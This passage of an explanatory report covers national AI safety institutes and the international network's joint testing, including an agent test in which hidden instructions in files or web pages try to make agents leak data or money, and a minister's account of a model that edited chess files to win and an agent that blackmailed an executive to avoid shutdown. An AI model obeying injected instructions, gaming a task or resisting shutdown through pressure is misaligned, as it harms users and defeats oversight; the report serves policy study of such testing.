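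Vaishnaw wanted research that used Indian data and reflected India's social, linguistic and economic diversity. India has 22 officially recognised languages and hundreds of others, and developers have far less text to train on in most of them than in English. A model may therefore give worse medical advice in Odia than in English, or miss an insult that depends on caste.

The projects the mission chose in 2025 fit this purpose. They included a detector for cloned voices, a study of gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and a tool that attacks language models to find their weaknesses. Only the attack tool resembles the UK institute's work.

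In November 2025 the Indian government published guidelines on AI governance that defined the institute's role. A group of senior officials would coordinate policy with advice from an expert committee, and the institute would supply technical advice and research. Existing laws and regulators would handle enforcement. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The summit put more weight on access to AI and its benefits for development than on the dangers of frontier models.

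By then the institute's visible output came from its partners' projects, and unlike Britain's institute, it had no record of testing models before deployment. The government had never asked it to do such testing, so it would be unfair to judge it a failure on those grounds. It is better to ask whether a hub with so little money can turn separate university projects into tests that companies and ministries use, and there is still little evidence that it can.

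India's institute has only one of the five features that identify the British model, a similar name that probably came from Britain. India changed the tasks and staffing, did not build the institute around British software, and made it part of a national development programme. The institute fits the second wave that Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024.

### Kenya, Germany and Italy: membership and institutes are separate things

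Kenya was not among the governments that backed the Network in Seoul, but it was a founding member, and the only African one, when the Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By then it had announced no details of an institute, so there was nothing to compare with Britain's.

Joining the Network first made sense for Kenya, which had little money to spend on testing. Thurnherr sorts the information that the British and American institutes hold by how risky it is to share. Lessons on how to set up and expand an institute, evaluation standards and software such as Inspect carry little risk, and Thurnherr thinks the two institutes should share them with the whole Network by default. Early access to models and the results of pre-release tests are riskier to share, because a leak could help rivals and damage the companies' trust in the institutes. Kenya could therefore expect help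 with building an institute, but not early access to frontier models.

Kenya could also help with Kiswahili, which the Network has included in its tests in several languages and which the larger institutes could hardly have checked on their own. Kenya is still best described as a member of the Network rather than as an example of the British model spreading to Africa.

Germany and Italy both backed the Network in Seoul, but neither was among its founding members six months later, when the AI Office represented the EU and France had its own seat. Neither appears to have founded a comparable national institute since. This matters less than it would outside the EU, because a German or Italian institute could not enforce the EU's rules on frontier models and would have to compete with the AI Office for the same few experts.

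Germany and Italy both have authorities for the rest of the AI Act. Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Italy passed a law in September 2025 that divided the work between its digital agency and its national cybersecurity agency. These agencies are regulators that deal mainly with AI systems in use.

Germany's Institute for AI Safety and Security is unrelated to the British institute despite the similar name, so a count of institutes by name would wrongly include it. It belongs to the German Aerospace Center, dates from 2021, and studies how to make AI dependable in aircraft, vehicles and power systems.

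### China's association

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not in the Network. In February 2025, around the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name translates more closely as a "research network" for AI development and safety, which describes it more accurately.

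The members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI, a think tank under the industry ministry, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Several of them test models seriously. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks that covers cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, much the same dangers that the British institute studies. But the members do this work themselves, and the association has no large testing team of its own.

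It also has no control over what companies release. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required security assessments and registration of many public chatbots since 2023, with a strong emphasis on political content. China therefore had compulsory pre-release checks well before the EU could enforce its rules, though the Chinese checks mostly covered different things.

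The association has so far been used mainly for diplomacy. Foreign governments that want to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts need an organisation to invite, and an internet regulator that also censors the web is awkward to invite. An association with a familiar-sounding English name gives both sides an alternative. The British example probably influenced how the founders presented it, since there would have been no reason to call it a counterpart if the institutes had not already existed. But it is organised differently, as a group of research bodies with official backing, no power over developers and no promise from any developer to hand over a model.

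## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

### What governments signed in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on two short texts, the Seoul Declaration and an annexed Statement of Intent. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Accounts differ on whether the leaders promised to create AI safety institutes or only to cooperate, but the wording of the texts is fairly clear.

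In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders said they "support existing and ongoing efforts" by the participants "to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". A government could meet this commitment through a research programme or a regulator, or without doing anything new. In the annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they commended the work of building such bodies and stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said cooperation "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and writing tests together.

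The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a broader statement. They planned to share good practice and test data "as appropriate", through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". Kenya and India signed this statement but not the leaders' texts. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed none of the three.

No government promised in these texts to found an institute, and even the Network was only an ambition. Australia, for example, was slow to create an institute, but it had not agreed to any deadline. Other accounts make the agreement sound firmer. The UK government announced that it had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network". The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the Statement "establishes" the Network, and according to Digital Policy Alert the parties agreed to adopt policies supporting institutes.

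### The first meeting

The US government hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, and the US institute became the first chair. Members without an institute could send experts from an "equivalent" government-backed body, according to Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

The network's ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had been possible members until September, when the American secretaries of commerce and state announced a list that included Kenya instead, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

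In their mission statement, the members called the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They chose four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These qualities are hard to object to, and members could agree on them without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

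The meeting's headline figure was more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists six pledges:

| Source | Pledge |
|---|---|
| USAID, the American aid agency | $3.8 million for one year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year |
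| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The pledges total about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the South Korean and Australian money. Each donor chose the research it would fund, so the pledges did not give the Network a budget. The largest pledge for a single year came from USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

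### One model, three scores

The most useful result presented in San Francisco came from a small trial in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether they would get the same scores. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The institutes knew two of the benchmarks were too easy to tell good models apart, but they were mainly studying their own methods.

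On school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, the UK institute at 94.8% and the US institute at 96.4%. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical. The testers then shared their code and read the model's answers together. The differences came from their limits on answer length and how their software picked out the final number. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

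The second gap was larger and did not come from an error. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 with the American testers, 77.5 with the Singaporeans and 73.3 with the British. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had asked for step-by-step reasoning. The difference of more than nine points between the British and American scores was almost as large as the gap between OpenAI's o1 and the best earlier model in the hacking test that the British and American institutes published the following month. Without a shared method, two governments could mistake a difference in the wording of their instructions for a difference between models.

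### Ten languages

Nine members, all but the United States, took part in the two later exercises. They published the first results of the second exercise in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, with Singapore, Japan and Britain as lead authors.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full. Members first translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts, although some languages had only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute then tested all the versions on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language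 checked its judgments.

Human judges found 85.1% of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

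The findings about the judging are probably more important. The judge model and the human judges disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge model had taken only the warning into account. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The judge model accepted a detailed answer because the answer mentioned legal advice, but the human judge thought it encouraged the test.

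Translation also changed what some prompts tested. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about infringing copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful. Evaluators therefore need to know a country's law and customs as well as its language.

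The scores are rough because most languages had few human judges and the published results came from a single run in each language. The report also does not identify which model got which score, so a developer or buyer could not use the scores to compare the two models.

### Agents that leak data, commit fraud or hack

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The nine members published its results in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver alongside a large machine-learning conference. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, American officials attended, though the US institute contributed to the tests only indirectly, through its version of a public hacking benchmark.

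Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The Kenyan team wrote ten of the tasks. In some tasks, the user asked the agent directly for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. In a third group, the request was innocent but vague, and a careful agent would ask before acting. The agent's tools were simulated.

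The agents passed far fewer tasks than the chat models had in the previous exercise. Across the languages, the larger agent passed an average of about 46% of tasks and the smaller about 23%. But the pass rate measured competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a vague, innocent task if it could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed for this reason.

The smaller agent scored eight points higher on protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that this was because it was worse at carrying out the harmful instructions in Farsi, not because it was more careful about them. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

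Judge models were also less reliable here than with chat. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one judge disagreed with people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. The judges were too lenient in most languages.

The UK institute led the part on hacking. British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models 119 practice hacking tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They gave each model ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process in an attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. The benchmark mattered far more, since Cybench was much harder than Intercode.

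On Intercode, both models often solved a task on one attempt and failed it on another. This happened on 57% of the tasks for one model and 49% for the other. A single run can therefore be a poor measure of what a model can do, which is a reason for caution about the fraud results and the earlier language results.

The testers also found faults in the tests. Problems with the practice computers showed up in 40% of one model's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues also made a small error about temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are and was one of the few settings that had a clear effect. In their statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E's performance, but their list of key findings names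 Model F, and the UK institute repeated the error in its summary.

Members learned a good deal about testing from the Network's three exercises, but little about the most dangerous models. None of the published reports describes a test of a model before its release; Britain and the United States did that testing without the other members.

### A new name and a first guide

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain and the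 United States had both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, and the new title probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The title also fits the joint exercises, which were mostly about measurement.

The two leading members, the United States and Britain, describe the Network differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US institute with founding the Network and hosting the San Diego meeting. NIST wants the work to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises to keep advocating for American interests. British ministers talk about trust and shared science. These aims are compatible as long as members are only deciding how to score tests, but they may conflict if members ever have to decide whether an American model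 is safe enough.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement. The points in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* include setting a clear aim before testing, reporting uncertainty, making results repeatable and considering other languages and cultures. The members left five questions open, including how to test a whole AI system (a model plus the software around it) and what information evaluators should share.

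They completed their first guide in July, when they met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, offers a sensible answer to the problem of the three scores. Testers comparing models should always grade the answers in the same way. They should also use the same instructions if they want to find out how well a particular prompt works. If they want to find out the most a model can do, they may need to write different instructions for each model, and should record every change. They should also check automatic grading against human judgement, which the second and third exercises had shown to be necessary.

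The guide is for independent evaluators using existing tests, and it draws heavily on guidance from NIST. It leaves out jailbreak testing, agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and how to interpret the results. These omissions include much of what governments most want to know about frontier models, though the institutes were bound to agree on the simpler tests first. Members planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

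### How much should the leading institutes share?

Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes share low-risk material with every Network member by default. They would decide case by case whether to share unfinished research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and the results of pre-release tests once a model is on sale. They would normally withhold unreleased models and their test results from the Network as a whole, but might still share this most sensitive material with a trusted ally.

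Thurnherr argues that sharing would also help the two institutes, because more people could work on the same problems and companies would face fewer conflicting demands. But Thurnherr acknowledges that if everyone uses the same methods, nobody may notice a shared mistake, and that an institute may find it hard to abandon a strategy that others have adopted.

A stronger objection is that the default would give smaller members mostly what they could get anyway. Britain already publishes its testing software and much of its research. Small institutes lack early warning about dangerous models, and under Thurnherr's proposal they usually still wouldn't receive it. The proposal also assumes that Britain and the United States have similar access and interests. But in September 2026, the US government briefly treated Britain as an outsider when it asked American companies to withhold new models from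 British testers.

In 2026 the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help with weapons, hacking or jailbreaks. It also wanted to keep some test questions secret because developers might train on them, which would make the scores meaningless. Although Canada starts from openness and Thurnherr from a check on risk, they would probably agree about most documents. Neither approach solves the problem of early warning. A brief alert that a new model had crossed a danger threshold, without the test details, would reveal much less than a full report and might be worth agreeing on in advance.

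### Could the institutes write international standards?

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that the institutes could help develop such standards because they have technical staff, official status and contacts abroad. International standards usually come from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They typically revise a standard every five years and charge for most of their documents. Fort compares three groups of countries that could work on the standards.

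| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The worldwide ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

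Fort would use all three and have the institutes take part in each to keep the results consistent. This is reasonable in principle, but it would be a lot of work for institutes with a few dozen staff. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that institutes may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies. The first group also has an obvious weakness, because a safety threshold chosen by eleven mostly rich signatories would affect people everywhere.

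The Network has come closest to the first option, though its guide sets no thresholds. The second looks unlikely while China is outside the Network and the US institute has orders to secure American dominance of international standards.

The guide could still gain legal weight in Europe. Fort points out that voluntary standards can become binding when lawmakers refer to them. Under the EU's code of practice, developers' tests of their most advanced models must be valid and reproducible, and officials need a way to judge whether they are. The guide's method would be a natural starting point because the AI Office helped to agree on it.

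### Did membership create institutes?

Most founding members of the Network did not create their institutes because they had joined it. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar in October 2024, a month before the Network first met: Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU, Singapore, Canada and France. All seven became founding members, so membership could have prompted a first institute in at most three places: South Korea, Australia and Kenya.

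South Korea offers the strongest evidence that the network led countries to create institutes, because it announced its institute at the Seoul summit and opened it in the month of the network's first meeting. But as the summit's host, it had a reason to announce one whether or not a network followed. Kenya belonged to the network without having an institute. India founded an institute in January 2025, while Germany and Italy signed the leaders' texts in Seoul without creating one. None of these three countries was a member in July 2026.

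The summit and the Network had more influence on names and timing than on the underlying organisations, which already existed in Singapore and France. Singapore gave a university centre its new title the day after the leaders' agreement. Two months after the San Francisco meeting, France grouped a public laboratory that already tested AI with three other bodies under a new name.

Naming a centre as a safety institute can lead to real work. Singapore's centre ran most of the language tests and led half of the exercise on agents, which it would have had little reason to do without partners in other countries. Australian researchers, many of them from CSIRO, were running hacking tests alongside the British and EU teams before their government had an institute.

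## Australia's institute, from the Seoul pledge to its opening

### Why it took two years

When Australia joined the Network in November 2024, it could rely on researchers at its science agency, CSIRO, but it did not open an institute until June 2026. The most likely reason for the delay is that the government first planned to regulate AI by law and turned to an institute only when it gave up that plan.

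The 2024 federal budget, released a week before the Seoul summit, included about A$40 million of new money for AI, according to the technology news site InnovationAus. The largest part, A$21.6 million over four years, was for the National AI Centre, which helps businesses use AI and was moving from CSIRO into the industry department. Another A$15.7 million over two years was for work on AI policy and regulation. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, was preparing "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI, possibly in an Australian AI Act, and had set up temporary expert bodies to advise on them. Ministers could easily put off creating an institute because a law was in preparation and CSIRO researchers were already working with the Network.

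Labor won the election of May 2025, but Husic lost his post, and by November the government had reportedly dropped the AI Act. Existing regulators would deal with AI instead, each in its own field. The institute, founded after ministers backed away from the law, partly replaced it. Britain's institute already existed when ministers there backed away from their promise to give it a basis in statute.

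### The campaign

In August 2024, more than 40 Australian AI experts called for an institute in a joint submission to a Senate inquiry. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release from Australians for AI Safety, the group behind the submission, also quotes witnesses at the inquiry. Lee Hickin of Microsoft pointed to the institutes that other countries were setting up and saw "a value" in Australia joining them. Soroush Pour thought an institute could help create a new export industry. His company, Harmony Intelligence, tests AI models and might well have profited from such an industry. David Pocock, an independent senator, said "That seems very doable to me" after hearing how much Britain and Canada were spending.

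In January 2025, the charity Good Ancestors asked the Treasury for between A$8 million and A$50 million a year to fund an institute, in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025). Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, was also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety. The charity's case was mainly economic. It estimated that AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, but said public distrust was holding back adoption. It argued that an institute would make people more confident, and that Australia could also sell its testing skills abroad.

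Good Ancestors put the cost at no more than 0.1% of these benefits. This comparison is weak because the benefits would come from faster adoption of AI in general, and the charity could not show how much of that an institute would cause. A better argument was that a government needs its own technical staff to oversee automated systems. A royal commission had highlighted this need after investigating Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients who often did not owe it.

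AI experts signed another open letter in March 2025, asking for an institute and an AI Act. The following month, *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) accused Australia of being the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had yet to meet its commitments. The article appeared in The Strategist, which is published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra.

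### Had Australia broken a promise?

The text of the Seoul commitment does not support the accusation, because a research programme was enough to meet the commitment and Australia had one at CSIRO. Australians for AI Safety had made the commitment look firmer in 2024 by quoting only "create or expand AI safety institutes" and leaving out the alternatives.

In April 2025, Australia was the only one of the seven signatories outside the EU without a national institute. Germany and Italy had none either, but both could rely to some extent on the EU's AI Office. The campaigners would have been right to say that Australia had fallen behind its peers.

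Ministers later accepted the campaigners' reading. When they announced the institute, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" in Seoul and was now delivering on it. Tim Ayres, who had succeeded Husic, agreed. It suited them to present a new policy as the fulfilment of an earlier commitment. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university centre in Sydney, welcomed the announcement as confirming a commitment to join the Network, though Australia had already joined a year earlier.

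Although the Seoul text was weak, campaigners could cite it against the government and draw embarrassing comparisons with the other signatories. This is fairly good evidence of emulation in Simmons and colleagues' sense. There is less evidence of learning, because the campaigners talked a good deal about what Britain and Canada spent and much less about what those countries' institutes had found.

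The Strategist article also argued that an institute would avoid the trouble with Washington that an AI Act might bring. An American trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta had complained to the US government about Australia's proposed AI rules. By the end of the year the Australian government had chosen the institute without the act, though nobody has shown that it did so because of American pressure.

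### The announcement and the National AI Plan

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025. At the press conference, Ayres said it would test and monitor AI models, advise on gaps in the law and be running "early in 2026" (Ayres 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). Charlton said the government preferred an institute to new legislation because any rules it made now would be out of date within six or twelve months, while an institute could keep learning. Detailed technical rules do age quickly, but a law can set general duties and leave the details to a regulator, as the EU's does.

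The ministers' first description of the institute was also more ambitious than the final one. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), published in December, said the institute would support existing regulators in ensuring compliance. This was more accurate, because the institute would have no power to make companies comply.

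This matters most for models built overseas, which include nearly all of the leading ones. The ministers did not discuss these models specifically at the press conference, but other people did in reactions collected by Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions called the institute an important first step towards making AI models follow Australian laws and standards, wherever their developers were based. Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, wanted a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" who could negotiate with companies for access. His colleague Alexander Saeri said the institute would also need enough computing power to examine frontier models. The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said the announcement did not make up for the government's "dithering".

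Mitchell and Noetel had different jobs in mind for the institute, and the government gave it both. A regulator applying Australian law to a foreign chatbot needs evidence of how the product affects people in Australia, much of which it can collect after release. Testers checking whether a new model could help someone build a weapon need the developer's cooperation, preferably before release.

The plan divides AI risks into "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from a model's capabilities and how its developer built and trained it. Downstream harms are the effects on people when somebody uses the system, such as a scam with a cloned voice or an unfair loan decision. Britain's institute works mostly on upstream risks and no longer focuses on bias, while Australia's institute has to help regulators uphold "legal standards of fairness and transparency".

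The Australian institute's remit is in one respect narrower than that of the UK institute, which studies the most serious dangers from AI, including those from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). The Australian plan leaves the most serious threats to the police, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Home Affairs, which leads on AI and national security. It also assigns national security agencies to work with foreign partners on the possibility of artificial general intelligence.

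### How much money, and for how long

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four financial years, from July 2025 to June 2029. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Additional Estimates Statements 2025-26* (2026) lists the yearly amounts, and Treasury's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* lists the later funding.

| Financial year | Funding |
|---|---|
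| 2025–26 | A$3.587 million |
| 2026–27 | A$10.526 million |
| 2027–28 | A$7.754 million |
| 2028–29 | A$7.981 million |
| Each year from 2029–30 | A$7.9 million |

The first four amounts total A$29.848 million. The Treasury rounds this to A$29.8 million, as does the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025-2026 Additional Estimates*, a table officials prepared for the Senate. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* gives the more common figure of A$29.9 million, which may come from rounding each year's amount before adding. Some accounts, including Weatherall (2026) in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, give A$29.4 million. This is probably a slip, since no way of rounding the total produces it. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* made a larger mistake by reporting almost A$30 million a year.

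The four-year funding averages about A$7.5 million a year, just under the bottom of the range that Good Ancestors had asked for. It pays for setup and about three years of operation, because the institute opened four weeks before the end of the first financial year. Funding also falls by a quarter after 2026–27, but because the A$7.9 million is ongoing, it makes it easier to offer permanent jobs.

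All of the money is "departmental" funding, which pays for a department's staff and running costs, rather than "administered" funding, the usual source of grants. The institute can still pay for research projects, but its founding budget includes no grants programme like those of the British and Canadian institutes.

### A branch of a department

The institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its web page lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

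The institute relies on other organisations for much of its work. CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity, are technical partners. The National AI Centre, in the same department, turns the institute's findings into practical guidance for businesses and the public. The government told the institute to consult unions, businesses and researchers. In April 2026 the department briefed unions, industry groups and charities on its plans.

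When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for a general manager, it stated that the institute "is not a regulator, and it is not a statutory body". A minister could therefore merge it with another branch, or close it, without asking Parliament. According to the advertisement, the institute would include technical AI safety experts alongside teams for policy, coordination and public engagement.

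The department wanted someone who understood how to test frontier models, knew the research on AI safety and could build relationships with developers in Australia and overseas. The person also had to understand Australian regulation, deal with the intelligence agencies and know the work of the Network. Applicants could come from industry, start-ups or universities. Few people have all of this experience, and most who do could earn far more at an AI company. The department accepted that a candidate might learn about international AI safety on the job.

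### A philosopher in charge

The job went to Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. In May 2026, ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, reported that Conroy had started earlier that month, citing two unnamed sources. The department confirmed the appointment but said Conroy's title was general manager for AI governance, leading the team that was setting up the institute. Pocock later asked in the Senate why the government had not announced the appointment.

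Conroy has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University, according to a speaker's biography from ASPI, the think tank that publishes The Strategist. She has worked mostly on the responsible use of AI by governments and armed forces. She was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems, and then helped the Queensland government write rules for evaluating AI. A framework she co-wrote became the national standard for governments in 2024. For the air force, she worked on the first AI system to run live on one of its aircraft, the P-8A Poseidon patrol plane. She described the system as "a helper, not a decider". She kept her air force role after joining the institute, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute*.

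This background suits half of the institute's remit very well. Conroy has spent years working on how people should supervise machines and how public bodies should assess them, and regulators need help with both. She is a weaker match for the leader Noetel had hoped for, someone focused on frontier models and well known to the companies that make them. The UK institute had hired people like that for its top research posts, but Australia would have to find such experience among less senior staff.

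By July the Australian institute's staff included people who had worked at the UK institute and at Google DeepMind, and Professor Paul Salmon was about to start as research lead for safety science.

### The opening and the first projects

The institute opened on 2 June 2026, though Ayres had promised it for "early" 2026. Charlton announced it at a business summit in Canberra, where the main theme was trust. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports that he cited survey results showing that 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 36% said they trusted the technology. He said Australia could either build a world-class AI industry or rely on foreign capability, and that low trust might discourage the investment it needed. Good Ancestors had made much the same argument 17 months earlier.

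Charlton gave a fuller account in July in a speech at the AI Safety Forum, a conference in Sydney. He called the institute "a national testing capability" and said it had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He did not name the models or describe any results, which makes the claim hard to judge, because "testing" could mean running a public benchmark on a released model or examining an unreleased one.

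Much of the speech was about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. In one of Charlton's examples, researchers asked leading models to beat a powerful chess program. One losing model reasoned that it had to win but "not necessarily to win fairly", and altered the files recording the pieces' positions. In another example, a developer gave an AI agent control of a fictional company's email. The agent learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon, and in 96% of trials it blackmailed the executive. Charlton stressed that this was a deliberately engineered simulation, and that it was better to discover such behaviour in a test than in use.

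Charlton described two projects. In one, the institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, are developing a framework for understanding the risks that arise when groups of AI agents interact. If a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, and both exchange messages with a delivery firm's agent, a false or malicious instruction could spread from one to the next. The whole system could fail even if each agent worked as its owner intended, and no single company would see the entire problem.

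CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. The project studies how people can oversee AI systems that do more work than anyone could check by hand, and how to verify that the systems still do what their users intend. Charlton expected results by the end of 2026.

These are sensible choices for a small team. Neither project requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and research on groups of agents is useful to regulators as well as scientists. But Charlton also said that Australia does not let aircraft fly without certification and should not let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure. Aircraft certification works because an airline cannot legally fly without it. The institute cannot certify anything, and Charlton said in the same speech that it would work with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

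The institute says it also works with frontier AI developers on safety and security under memorandums of understanding, but it does not name the companies on its page or say whether they provide models before release. As in Britain, developers choose whether to give the institute access to their models.

### The argument over size

Ayres had to defend the institute's budget on the day it opened. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) lists Pocock among the senators at that day's hearing on the industry department's spending. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, written for the Australian Associated Press, reports that Pocock compared the institute's funding with that of its British and Canadian counterparts and said the government was "out of step with most Australians" on AI. Ayres replied that the investment was substantial and that the institute would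 "get stronger and better over time".

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, made the boldest proposal for a larger budget on 30 April. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026), she asked for A$100 million a year, more than 13 times the average annual funding the government had promised. She made a business case, arguing that the money would be a tiny part of a A$735 billion federal budget and could make Australia a leader in AI safety and standards while the field was still young. She also warned that a government without technical expertise might fall back on heavy-handed regulation.

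In the full article, on the website Pearls and Irritations, Chaney wrote that the UK institute received 16 times as much money as Australia's, which is roughly correct for annual funding. She said this funding was why British testers had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while Australia had "no such opportunity".

Money is only part of the explanation, and the September 2026 dispute showed that even Britain's budget could not guarantee access. A$100 million would have paid for more specialists and computing power in Australia, which are useful even without early access. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A well-equipped Australian team could test open-weight models to learn what the leading models could do a few months earlier.

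Other supporters of a larger budget asked for less. The website Failure First reports that in a January 2026 survey by Good Ancestors, 77% of 139 AI safety professionals recommended an operating budget of at least A$25 million. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, wrote that speakers who called for more money at the July forum, which the institute sponsors, had strong support. Both groups consisted largely of people who work in AI safety or care about it, so their support for a larger budget is not surprising.

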